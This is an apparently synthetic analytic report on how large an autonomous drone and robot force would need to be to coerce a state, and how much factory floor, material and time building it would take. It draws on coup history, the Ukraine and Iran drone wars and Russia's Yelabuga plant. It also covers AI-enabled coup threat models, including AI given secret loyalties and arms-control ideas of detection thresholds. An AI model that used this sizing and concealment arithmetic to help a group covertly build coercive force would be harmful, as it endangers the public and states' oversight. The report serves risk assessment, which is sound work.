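# The Physical Footprint of a Militarily Significant Autonomous Force

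## The question and how a footprint is calculated

An autonomous force is a body of armed drones or ground robots that a few people can command without human pilots or soldiers. Its footprint is the floor area, land, power, materials, money, workers and time needed to produce it. Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a small group could assemble such a force inside a functioning state before anyone stopped it, and much of the disagreement depends on how large the footprint would be.

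*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. They grant that building a private army today is slow and visible, because it takes recruits, instructors, arms and somewhere to house them, and any of the people involved can talk. But they argue that AI able to do both mental and physical work could make it fast and secret. Software would handle design, planning and purchasing, and robots would do the factory work, replacing the people who now slow a conspiracy down or expose it.

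Sceptics answer that an army of machines would need factories, metal, batteries and electricity on a scale that states would notice. To refute the secret build-out claim, they must show that, even with generous allowance for automation, the smallest force able to coerce a state would leave a footprint that somebody notices and understands in time to act. The size of present drone factories is not enough evidence, because the claim concerns factories that AI would run. Nor is it enough to show only that the build-out would be slow or only that it would be visible, since a force could be ready before a government reacted if it was built secretly over five years or openly in five weeks.

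### Where "militarily significant" comes from

Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem in deciding how much cheating a treaty could survive. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave their answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1988, during its review of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on the New START nuclear treaty of 2010, reprints his definition of "effective verification": if the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States "would be able to detect such violation in time to respond effectively", and so deny the violator any benefit. In 2010 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, gave the committee nearly the same criterion, that the United States could detect a violation and respond well before it threatened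 national security.

The test is whether the other side would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. The treaty can still work if smaller violations go undetected. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, defines militarily significant violations as those that might undermine the security of the treaty's members, and traces the idea to the nuclear talks of the 1970s. Officials then called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it met this standard. The Reagan administration also wanted to detect minor violations, for political reasons, and renamed the standard "effective", but Woolf observes that the two standards were much alike in testimony.

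Nitze's reason for tolerating some concealment, that a usable force needs more than weapons, bears directly on the private-army dispute. In a December 1987 speech, preserved in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile on its territory. But he said it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States detecting the activity, and that without those things the missiles would not be a militarily significant capability. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his Senate testimony, he added that a clandestine force was possible only at great cost and risk, and with declining reliability.

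For a private army, "militarily significant" means large enough to change which demands a state can safely refuse. Nitze's reasoning only partly applies here. Robots don't need barracks full of trainees, because one trained program can run on every machine, and small drones don't need anything like a missile base. Testing is the item on his list most likely to still apply, and the war in Ukraine provides some evidence about it.

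### The machines, and how autonomous they are

This report considers forces made up of three classes of machine. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot today usually steers using the view from its camera. A long-range one-way drone, of the Iranian-designed Shahed type, has a propeller or a jet engine, flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. A ground robot is a humanoid, four-legged, wheeled or tracked machine that can hold or patrol a place.

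Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellite signals, and some of the designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in the specialist newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Kryzhanivska also reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system.

Most accounts from the autumn of 2026 nevertheless describe partial autonomy. In September, McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. Both armies were using drones whose software recognises targets, navigates and steers the final approach. The software is useful because it keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts the link to its pilot, though it could not yet replace the operator entirely, according to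 a report that month by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). In October, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027.

These reports are compatible if we distinguish a single machine from a force. Individual drones that pick their own targets already exist. McAuliffe thinks it is plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years. On that estimate, the small-drone part of an autonomous force is close, but nobody has it yet. Missing software is therefore a weak basis for scepticism. Autonomy also adds very little to the footprint. Kryzhanivska notes that the Russian guidance systems run on cheap, widely available components,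 including a small computer of a kind that sells for about $100.

Testing seems harder to avoid. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia is testing AI-guided jet drones on Ukrainian cities. Russia sent about 60 to 65 of them at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and Luzghin believes this was partly to calibrate the guidance and collect footage of the results. If he is right, even a state with years of combat data still finds open trials useful. A private builder would have to test in simulation, which would give less confidence in the weapons, or on remote ground, which would bring more exposure.

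### The arithmetic

Three short formulas turn a force into a footprint:

- required rate = force size ÷ build time
- floor area = required rate ÷ output density
- total cost, materials or energy = force size × the amount per unit

Output density is the number of units a factory produces per square metre of floor per year. It depends on how tightly the plant packs its machines and people, how many hours it runs and how quickly it finishes each unit.

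Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group wants 12,000 identical machines in one year. Each costs $1,000, contains 5 kilograms of material, and takes 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and ten hours of labour to produce. The factory's output density is four machines per square metre per year, so it needs 12,000 ÷ 4, or 3,000 square metres of floor, a little under half a football pitch. The whole order takes $12 million, 60 tonnes of material and 1.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 2,000 working hours per person per year, it also takes 60 full-time workers.

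Now let the group hurry, and finish in six months. The required rate doubles to 24,000 a year, and with it the floor, to 6,000 square metres, and the workforce, to 120. The money, the tonnes and the kilowatt-hours stay the same, although they pass through the gates in half the time. A patient group with five years to spend could manage with 600 square metres and a dozen workers. Combining the first two formulas gives the general rule:

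floor area × build time = force size ÷ output density

For a given force and kind of factory, a smaller building takes longer to produce the force and so has to be kept secret for longer. The claim that AI could make a build-out both fast and secret is therefore largely a claim that AI would raise output density and reduce the need for labour. If robots working around the clock raised the density in the example from four to sixteen, the one-year plant would shrink to 750 square metres and might employ almost nobody, but it would still take in 60 tonnes of material. Automation can cut the number of workers much more easily than the amount of material delivered, unless better designs also use less material in each machine.

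The formulas assume a factory that runs at full speed from the first day, which no factory does. If fitting out the plant takes the first six months, it must build all 12,000 machines in the remaining six, and the floor area it needs rises from 3,000 to 6,000 square metres. If output then climbs steadily from zero over those six months, the average rate is only half the peak. The plant must be large enough for the peak, which is now 48,000 machines a year and requires 12,000 square metres. Timing assumptions alone change the answer by a factor of four, so the results are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

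Force size is a stock, the number of machines that exist on a given day, while production rate is a flow. Some uses of force need only a stock, because a group can make drones slowly, store them, and release them all in one night. Others need a flow, because the attacker fires drones about as fast as the factory makes them. The factory then has to keep working after the war starts, when opponents are looking for it.

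Observers have generally found flows, such as missiles leaving a factory, easier to count than stocks, such as missiles in storage. Under the INF and START treaties, U.S. monitors at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia watched missile production for more than 20 years. Yet a U.S. Senate committee conceded in 2010 that it would remain difficult to determine with certainty how many mobile missiles Russia held outside its deployed force.

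Published factory figures usually cover only final assembly and leave out the space where suppliers make the motors, batteries, chips, airframes and explosives. If the components in the invented example needed nine times as much floor as the assembly, the full chain would cover 30,000 square metres, and the assembly hall would be one tenth of that. A builder's site can fall anywhere between these two sizes, depending on how many of the components it makes itself. Buying components keeps the site small but leaves a trail of orders, payments and shipments. Making them removes much of that trail but requires a far larger site and a supply of raw materials. No factory can combine the buyer's small floor area with the maker's short paper trail, so an estimate that assumes both is wrong.

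### Detection and recognition

Detection means noticing that a site or a flow of goods exists, while recognition means knowing that it serves a hostile force. Recognition can come years after detection, and secrecy may depend more on that delay than on hiding anything.

Woolf describes a comparable division of labour in arms control. Monitoring systems such as satellites and radars collect data. Analysts sort the data, weigh their reliability and assemble a picture. Political leaders then decide whether the picture shows a violation, which Woolf stresses is a matter of judgement because some uncertainty nearly always remains. A treaty makes this work easier because it lists what the parties may and may not have, so observers know what to look for. It can also require the parties to declare sites, exchange data and admit inspectors. There is no such list for a private army, but a government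 has powers over a company on its own soil that no treaty inspector had in the Soviet Union, if it has a reason to use them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that buildings can be visible and still reveal little about their purpose. Biopreparat, which the U.S. Senate report calls a massive infrastructure, researched and produced weapons under the cover of civilian activities. A drone factory is even easier to disguise, since civilian firms make drones, motors and batteries in large numbers.

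The detection threshold is how large a thing must be before a given observer has a good chance of noticing it within a stated time, so it depends on the observer as well as the object. The logic appears in the same report's discussion of warhead inspections, where confidence that nobody was cheating rose with the number of inspections and with the scale of cheating one was worried about. In an invented example, ten random checks have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if one missile in twenty is in breach, and about 89 per cent if one in five is. The same holds for a hidden build-out spread over many sites, because each site is smaller but there are more of them to find.

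Warning time is the interval between recognition and the moment the force is ready for use. Nitze's test is in effect whether that interval exceeds the time a state needs to respond. Very large programmes easily meet this test. The Senate report considers a US attempt to build the 2,000 or more interceptors needed to stop Russia's missiles, when more than a decade of effort had produced 30. Russia could watch the planning, construction and deployment, and would have ample time to react.

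Extra time helps a state only if it can and will act. Woolf recalls that many Cold War analysts expected the United States to detect Soviet violations but lack the means or will to respond. The Senate report concedes that in the biological weapons case, Washington could do little beyond publicising the evidence and preparing for possible attack. A government facing a private factory on its own territory is better placed because it can send the police, unless the people who would have to give that order are part of the plot.

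### Four benchmark forces

Estimating a footprint starts with a force size. The four benchmarks below are illustrative and range from a single attack to an occupation. No government uses them as thresholds. Their sizes are based on past wars, coups and raids, and each assumes the force is built in twelve months. "Small drones" means FPV-class drones.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Purpose | Average output needed |
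|---|---|---|---|
| Raid force | 1,000 small drones | One surprise attack | About 80 a month |
| Capital force | 10,000 small drones and 2,000 ground robots, roughly a few battalions | Seizing a seat of government | About 830 drones and 170 robots a month |
| Campaign force | 60,000 long-range one-way drones | A year of bombardment, with drones fired as they are made | 5,000 a month |
| Garrison force | 200,000 ground robots, or 20 per 1,000 people | Holding down a country of ten million | About 17,000 a month |

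The required rate is 200 times as high for the garrison force as for the raid force. The difference in footprint is even greater, because a robot that can hold a street corner contains far more material and costs far more to make than a single-use drone.

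## How large a force would be needed: wars, coups and raids

Nobody has yet coerced a state with an autonomous force, so the benchmark sizes rest on analogy with a covert drone raid, military coups, two wars of long-range bombardment and past counterinsurgency campaigns. These cases indicate roughly how much force each task has taken, but people did much of the work in all of them, including piloting the drones, planning the coups and walking the patrols. The cases do not establish whether the same number of machines could do the same tasks, which for coups and occupations is harder to determine than how much force was used.

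### The raid force

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used 117 first-person-view drones to attack bombers and other military aircraft at Russian air bases. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said the operation took one year, six months and nine days to prepare, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2025).

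Ukraine said it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, a figure also given in Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Independent counts are lower. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared video of the attack with satellite images and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. By the satellite counts, Ukraine used eight to ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. One of the five planned strikes failed completely because munitions exploded on the way to the base.

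Russia had 18 months to discover the plot and did not. Few people knew enough to betray it, and Maliuk said that even those who made the drones did not know which operation they were for. The cargo included items that Russia bars from import, and customs officers raised difficulties but did not recognize the plot. By Maliuk's account, the SBU settled those difficulties with bribes. The case is weaker evidence about whether factories can be hidden, because the SBU built the drones outside Russia, where Russian police could not search.

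The benchmark of 1,000 drones is nearly nine times the size of Spider's Web. That is generous for a single attack, but it allows for a less capable attacker. The SBU had a state's money, years of combat experience and its pick of pilots, who flew the drones remotely. According to Janes, the SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. A private group that relied on software from launch to impact would probably lose more drones. Even so, a footprint estimate should allow for a raid with about a hundred drones, because a raid of that size has already succeeded.

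Ukraine's operation succeeded as an attack, but it did not make Russia do anything Ukraine wanted. *The Geography of Coercion*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines coercion as using force, and threatening more, to compel an opponent to take a particular action. The opponent gives in to avoid further harm. A group that has used its whole stock of weapons in one night has nothing left to threaten with, unless its victims believe it has a second stock.

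Russia responded that week with a barrage of hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles. Its launches of long-range drones then rose from about 4,000 in May to 6,300 in July. The raid could not have directly stopped those drones, since they don't need bombers, but there is no sign that losing the aircraft made Moscow more willing to settle. A raid could matter more politically if it began a coup, in which case the relevant benchmark is the capital force.

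### The capital force

A few hundred or a few thousand soldiers have sometimes been enough to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers, so the benchmark's 2,000 ground robots correspond to two to five battalions if one robot replaces one soldier. The 10,000 small drones have no counterpart in past coups, but they loosely substitute for the armour and aircraft that rebel units might otherwise bring.

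Ghana's coup of February 1966 began with a force of this size. A column of about 600 soldiers set out from the north, joined other units in Accra and overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah while he was abroad. But successful coups are a biased sample, because they leave out plotters who had as many troops and lost. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards captured the lower house of parliament with the deputies inside. They surrendered the next day, after King Juan Carlos condemned the coup on television and most of the army stayed in barracks. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup sent thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. They failed to get their units to storm the Russian parliament and lost within three days.

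The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this pattern in *Seizing Power* (2014) by treating a coup as a coordination game. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a war within their own army, so each backs the side he expects his colleagues to back. Plotters win by making it look as if they have already won, which is why they so often seize broadcasting stations and announce that they are in power. On this theory, the size of a force matters mostly because it affects what officers expect to happen, and six hundred soldiers are enough if everyone believes that nobody will resist them.

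Machines have some advantages in creating that belief. A human plotter's troops may waver, as the Soviet ones did, and officers on the other side can hope they will. Robots loyal to one person would not waver, so a commander deciding whether to resist could not count on the coup collapsing from within. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that the same AI could help with strategy and propaganda, which directly affect what officers expect of one another.

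But a private robot army would lack much of what makes officers stand aside. In most coups, the plotters belong to the same army as the people they want to win over. They share friends and grievances, and they can credibly promise that careers will continue. Machines arriving from an unknown factory would look more like an invasion, which would give the army an obvious reason to fight back together. Revealing the force early would give the state time to act, but hiding it until the last day would give officers no reason to fear it beforehand. Everyone would then judge who was likely to win from the first fight, which the attacker would enter with weapons never used in combat.

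A president or chief of staff who attempted a coup with 2,000 obedient robots could present them as lawful security forces, and the army might hesitate long enough for the coup to succeed. The capital benchmark is therefore plausible for an insider whom part of the state already obeys. It may be far too small for outsiders, who would have to defeat the army instead of persuading it, because even a mid-sized army has tens of thousands of soldiers.

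Two of the routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* also need no private factory. Plotters might take over robots that the state's military has deployed, either by hacking them or by building a secret loyalty into the AI that runs them. The footprint would be the state's, visible and officially explained, so an estimate of what a private army needs can't be used to put a limit on this danger.

### The campaign force

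A bombardment gives both sides more time to learn and adjust than a coup does. Russia first launched Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in September 2022. Hubina's *OSINT Report* puts launches at up to 500 a month by July 2024 and almost 4,200 in March 2025. Ukrinform's *Not a single day without Shahed attacks on Ukraine in September* reports 1,339 launches for September 2024. Anokhin (2026) counts 54,538 launches across 2025 in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, an analysis for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group.

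The benchmark of 60,000 is rounded up from that figure. Launches roughly levelled off in the summer of 2025, which Anokhin reads as a possible sign that factories had reached their limit or were short of components, but they have risen slightly since. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives a new peak of 6,583 for April 2026. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, from the newsletter Owl Insight (2026), gives 6,421 for November 2026, more than two fifths of them jet-powered.

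| Month | Drones launched at Ukraine | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1,339 | 83%, counting only those shot down | Ukrinform |
| January 2025 | 2,629 | 97% | Anokhin |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 89% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% | Anokhin |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | Owl Insight |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because Anokhin's figures count every drone that did not hit as intercepted, while Ukrinform's percentage for September 2024 leaves out drones brought down by jamming. Still, the defence has stopped at least four in five drones throughout. The share that got through grew from about 3 per cent in January 2025 to nearly 19 per cent in October.

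Anokhin estimates that about 59 per cent of the drones Russia launched in 2025 were strike drones. The rest were decoys, which mainly distract and exhaust air defences. If all 60,000 drones in the campaign benchmark carried warheads, the force would have nearly twice Russia's striking power that year. A group that wanted only to match Russia could build about 35,000 strike drones and 25,000 simpler decoys, which would leave a smaller footprint.

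Russia's drones scored 7,263 hits in 2025, causing severe damage. CSIS found that reports of damage, counted by region, rose from 358 in 2023 to 1,553 in 2025. One night in December 2025, an attack with nearly 500 drones and various missiles left more than a million people without electricity. Ukraine still did not capitulate, and CSIS concludes that the campaign had not broken the country's political cohesion or fully degraded its power grid, though it leaves open that the effects may accumulate.

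Ukraine has run its own drone campaign, apparently a larger one. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) totals the Russian defence ministry's daily claims at more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down between January and November 2026. Owl Insight considers the ministry's figures heavily manipulated, and Ukraine does not publish its launch numbers. But even if the true number were half the ministry's total, the downed drones alone would exceed the benchmark. Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that Russia claimed to have intercepted 1,336 in one November night. Russia claimed even more the following night.

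Neither government has given in, despite many months of bombardment at the scale of the campaign force. A private attacker might achieve less or more with the same force. Russia used its drones alongside ballistic and cruise missiles and a large ground army. Anokhin notes that much of the value of mass drone attacks comes from using up air defences so that missiles get through. A group with only drones would lose that benefit. On the other hand, Ukraine has foreign support and by now some of the most practised air defences in the world. A state without these advantages would stop fewer drones and might suffer as many hits from a much smaller force.

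### The 2026 Iran war

Iran's campaign in the Gulf comes closer to that second case, since its targets were smaller countries whose critical sites lay close to Iran. From 28 February 2026 until the ceasefire of 7 April, Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones, around 120 a day, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Defenders intercepted about 90 per cent. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* counts 2,256 drones aimed at the United Arab Emirates, 852 at Kuwait and roughly 612 at Saudi Arabia. The Emirates reported intercepting 1,342 of the 1,422 drones they had detected by 8 March, or 94 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026).

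Russia fired more than twice as many drones at Ukraine as Iran fired in the Gulf over nearly the same weeks, and a similar share was intercepted. Yet the Washington Institute judges that Iran's campaign had disproportionately severe strategic effects. Iran's drones and missiles disrupted the oil industry, cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent and paralysed commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The institute attributes the difference largely to geography, since many critical targets in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* adds that in the first week Iran used drones more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive interceptors than to inflict direct military damage.

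This is the best evidence that a few thousand long-range drones can harm a whole region. It is harder to establish whether they coerced anyone, because fighting resumed in the summer. In July, *Iran expands attacks on Gulf states after US strikes* (Holland, Hafezi and colleagues, 2026) reported heavy exchanges and a new Iranian declaration that the strait was closed. *Drones attack Iran's neighbours as Tehran appears to test Trump's latest pause* (Abdallah, Elwelly and Abouhassira, 2026) reported that the United States abruptly suspended its air strikes two weeks later, while drone attacks on Iran's neighbours continued. By early September, *Live updates* (Borbon, Menon and Nandkeolyar, 2026) was describing new clashes amid a deadlock.

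Iran may have won pauses, but it also had missiles, militias and a coastline on the strait, so nobody can isolate the drones' share of the effect. The size of force needed also depends on the demand. Russia asked Ukraine to give up territory and much of its sovereignty, while Iran was trying to make a war against it expensive. A government will accept greater losses to survive than to keep a particular military operation going, so a force that wins a pause may be far too small to win a surrender.

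Most of the drones Iran launched came from the thousands it had when the war began. It launched 85 to 90 per cent of the total in the first two to three weeks. At the end of March the US military said that it had damaged or destroyed about two thirds of Iran's drone production facilities and machinery, and that launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Iran could still launch 20 to 50 a day in early April, and it had a large territory to disperse across. A private group would lack such territory, so it would probably have to win with the drones it had already made.

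### The garrison force

Holding a country requires a presence in its streets. Estimates of the force needed usually start with *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He compared past operations by the number of security personnel per inhabitant instead of per insurgent. According to Small Wars Journal, he looked at 13 cases and concluded that success required about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 people. For a country of ten million, the garrison benchmark is therefore 200,000.

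The 2006 US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual included the ratio, but revisions in 2013 and 2014 dropped it. Thirteen cases are a small sample, and studies of larger samples have produced conflicting results. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) summarises seven statistical studies. One found a meaningful relationship between troop density and the outcome, and three found none. Two found a relationship when they measured density inside particular areas of operation, but one of these, by Friedman, found no statistical support for a threshold at 20 or any other level.

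Estimates of the number of troops needed differ just as much. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that the US Army's Center for Army Analysis put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, rising with the level of violence. In a regression on past campaigns, the estimated chance of success was 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and 75 per cent with 40. In a country of ten million, those densities mean 28,000, 160,000 and 400,000 troops. The benchmark falls within this range, but the highest figure is about 14 times the lowest.

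All of these figures are for people, and a robot could be worth more or less than a person. Soldiers sleep, take leave and work in shifts. If a robot could cover three soldiers' shifts and needed little time for charging and repair, 67,000 robots would do the work of 200,000 soldiers. The robots could instantly share everything they saw, and they would not desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that AI workers could replace people on strike, which would remove one of the oldest ways to resist an occupier.

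The number may also need to be adjusted upwards. Patrols learn a lot from residents who choose to talk to them, and people may be less willing to confide in a usurper's robot. They may also be more willing to attack it, since destroying a robot kills nobody. Robots break down, and their repair shops, spare parts and chargers would need guarding. If one robot did only half a soldier's work, the benchmark would rise to 400,000. No occupier has tried replacing soldiers with robots, so there is no historical evidence on whether the number should be adjusted up or down.

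A successful coup could make the garrison force unnecessary, because new rulers normally inherit the police, the courts and the army, which go on keeping order much as before. A ruler needs the garrison force only if all of them refuse to obey. It is therefore too large for sceptics to treat as the minimum. If the capital force is the smallest that can coerce a state, proving that nobody could hide 200,000 robots does little to show that nobody could hide enough to coerce one.

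### Could small drones besiege a city?

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in a July 2026 essay that large numbers of small autonomous drones could make a city uninhabitable without occupying it. If so, the force required could be even smaller. In his scenario, the first attack would kill many people. The surviving drones would then wait, so that nobody could safely leave shelter and no food or medical help could come in. He compares the result to the Ukrainian front line, with civilians in place of soldiers, and calls drones used this way a new class of weapon of mass destruction.

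Choussat's argument depends on the attacker not caring whom it kills. He says battlefield drones still need people largely because the drones have to tell enemies from friends and find the weak points of hardened targets. A drone that may attack anyone needs much less judgement. Choussat points out that drones can already map the inside of buildings and find people there, and he expects drones that do both to cost at most thousands of dollars each within a few years. He also assumes that the drones reach the city in large numbers, that enough of them survive the first days, and that they stay dangerous for days or weeks before their batteries die.

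He considers the main defences and discounts each one:

- Jamming does nothing to a drone that takes no signals from outside.
- Interceptors often cost more than a small drone does, and radar has trouble picking the drone out from birds, trees and buildings.
- Nets cover only part of a city, and drones can get around or through them.
- Energy weapons that burn out electronics lose much of their effect among buildings, which shield the drones.

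All of these also have to be in place beforehand, which gives an attacker time to study them.

Choussat's claim about jamming is well supported, as fibre-optic drones in Ukraine already show, but the rest of his argument is less certain. Defences that fail on their own may work well enough together, and he describes long netted corridors in Ukraine that keep roads usable under constant attack. He also writes that three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. His scenario barely accounts for how a government would respond during the weeks of a siege, when it could clear the city district by district and bring in equipment from elsewhere. The separate technologies exist, but nobody has shown them working together across a city.

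The siege would also end when the batteries ran out, unless the attacker could keep sending drones, as in the campaign force. Choussat expects the main users to be rogue states seeking a deterrent. They have territory from which to make the threat and keep production going. A group inside the country it wants to rule would be destroying what it hoped to gain, and it would have to convince the government that it could do so before the police arrived. Still, if Choussat is right about the technology, a group could threaten a state with small drones alone. Its demand might be narrow, such as the release of prisoners or the end of an investigation, and its footprint would be far smaller than that of any force with thousands of ground robots.

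The benchmarks remain usable as round numbers for calculating footprints, provided that the ranges go with them.

| Benchmark | Nearest cases | Plausible range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid force: 1,000 small drones | Spider's Web, 117 drones | About 100 to a few thousand | What the attacker wants to hit. The raid did damage but won no concession. |
| Capital force: 10,000 small drones and 2,000 ground robots | Coups by a few hundred to a few thousand soldiers | Several hundred machines for an insider, tens of thousands for an outsider | Whether officers would stand aside for machines |
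| Campaign force: 60,000 long-range one-way drones | Russia, 54,538 launches in 2025; Iran, about 4,400 in under six weeks | About 4,000 to more than 120,000 | The size of the demand and the strength of the defences. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has capitulated. |
| Garrison force: 200,000 ground robots | Quinlivan's 13 cases | 28,000 to 400,000 if one robot equals one soldier | The disputed ratio, and how many soldiers one robot replaces |

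## What known drone factories produce, and on how much floor

Estimating the floor area needed to build a force requires knowing how many drones a real plant makes per square metre. Drone makers tend to publish a plant's capacity or its size, but hardly any publish both. The best-documented plant is Russia's main factory for long-range one-way drones, in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan. Researchers have measured its buildings on satellite images, leaked documents give its early contracts and staffing plans, and the Ukrainian air force counts its drones when they reach Ukraine.

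### Yelabuga's buildings

Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) give sizes and dates for most of the site in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a CSIS study. They believe final assembly and shipping began in two halls of 38,000 square metres each, which Russia took over from an earlier construction project. In February 2025 the factory extended its security wall around two newer halls next door. The four halls total 117,600 square metres and form the core of the plant. The surrounding buildings are probably used to make or store components such as engines and guidance systems.

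| Buildings | Floor (m²) | Work began | Shell complete | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two original halls (core) | 76,000 | March 2021, fitting out from August 2022 | April 2022 | September 2023 |
| Facilities 8 and 9 (core) | 41,600 | March 2024 | September 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Facility 5 | 38,500 | August 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Facility 11 | 52,200 | February 2023 | September 2023 | About June 2024 |
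| Facility 6 | 21,000 | November 2023 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Facility 7 | 22,800 | April 2024 | July 2024 | No date given |
| Facility 15 | 71,200 | April 2025 | About February 2026 | No date given |

The total is about 323,000 square metres, or 252,000 without Facility 15. The shell of Facility 15 was finished only in early 2026, so it can have added little or nothing to output before then. Both totals leave out two groups of buildings that may have joined production in 2025, because the study gives no size for them.

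Roof area measured from satellite images understates the floor area of a building with several storeys, but the error seems small here. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) examines leaked plans for a production building of 40,000 square metres, only 5 per cent more than the satellite measurement of each original hall. The halls therefore probably have one main storey.

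### Three output densities

Bermudez and colleagues cite reports that the plant makes more than 5,500 drones a month, or 66,000 a year. The number of drones made per unit of floor space varies widely depending on which floor space is counted. The last column shows how much floor space would be needed, at each density, to build the campaign force of 60,000 long-range drones in a year.

| What is counted | Area | Drones per m² per year | Area for the campaign force |
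|---|---|---|---|
| Four core halls | 117,600 m² | 0.56 | 107,000 m² |
| All production and warehouse buildings with published sizes | 323,000 m² | 0.20 | 294,000 m² |
| The whole drone complex | 2.82 km² | 0.023 | 2.6 km² |

The smallest of these areas is about 15 football pitches of factory floor and the next about 40.

The 2.82 square kilometres are almost certainly land, although the study calls them only "space". The measured production buildings make up about a ninth of the figure. Most of the complex's other buildings are dormitories with room for about 20,000 workers, which would add only 400,000 square metres of floor even at a generous 20 square metres per worker. That would leave about two million square metres unaccounted for, and the complex also has large car parks, one of them covering 43,000 square metres. So 2.6 square kilometres is an estimate of the site that a comparable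 factory town would occupy. *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, also gives a land area when it reports an expansion of more than 1,000 hectares, or more than ten square kilometres, some of it for roads and warehouses.

A builder who bought nearly all components would need something like the floor area of the core halls. One who made more of them would need the larger floor area, though even that leaves out much of the supply chain. According to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*, the Ukrainian research group Frontelligence Insight found that Yelabuga depends on China for at least 41 components, including engines. Other Russian enterprises make warheads and anti-jamming units, according to Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024) in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed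 136 Drones*. A builder without those suppliers would need more than 294,000 square metres, but nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

### What the 5,500 a month includes

The output figure is the weakest number in the calculation, because Bermudez and colleagues took it from other reports and acknowledge that imagery cannot confirm production rates. The figure can be checked against launches, because Russia seems to keep few drones in stock. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones*, mentions a June report that drones strike Ukraine within days of leaving the factory. By Anokhin's count, Russia launched about 5,340 drones a month from the summer of 2025, close to the output figure of 5,500.

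But those launches included decoys and came from all of Russia's plants. RNZ (2025) reported that Yelabuga also makes decoys, so the 5,500 probably includes them. In the last quarter of 2025, Russia launched about 3,160 attack drones a month, a rate of 38,000 a year. If the core halls made all of these, they produced 0.32 attack drones per square metre per year. The true density was probably a little lower, because a second line in the city of Izhevsk made some of the 38,000.

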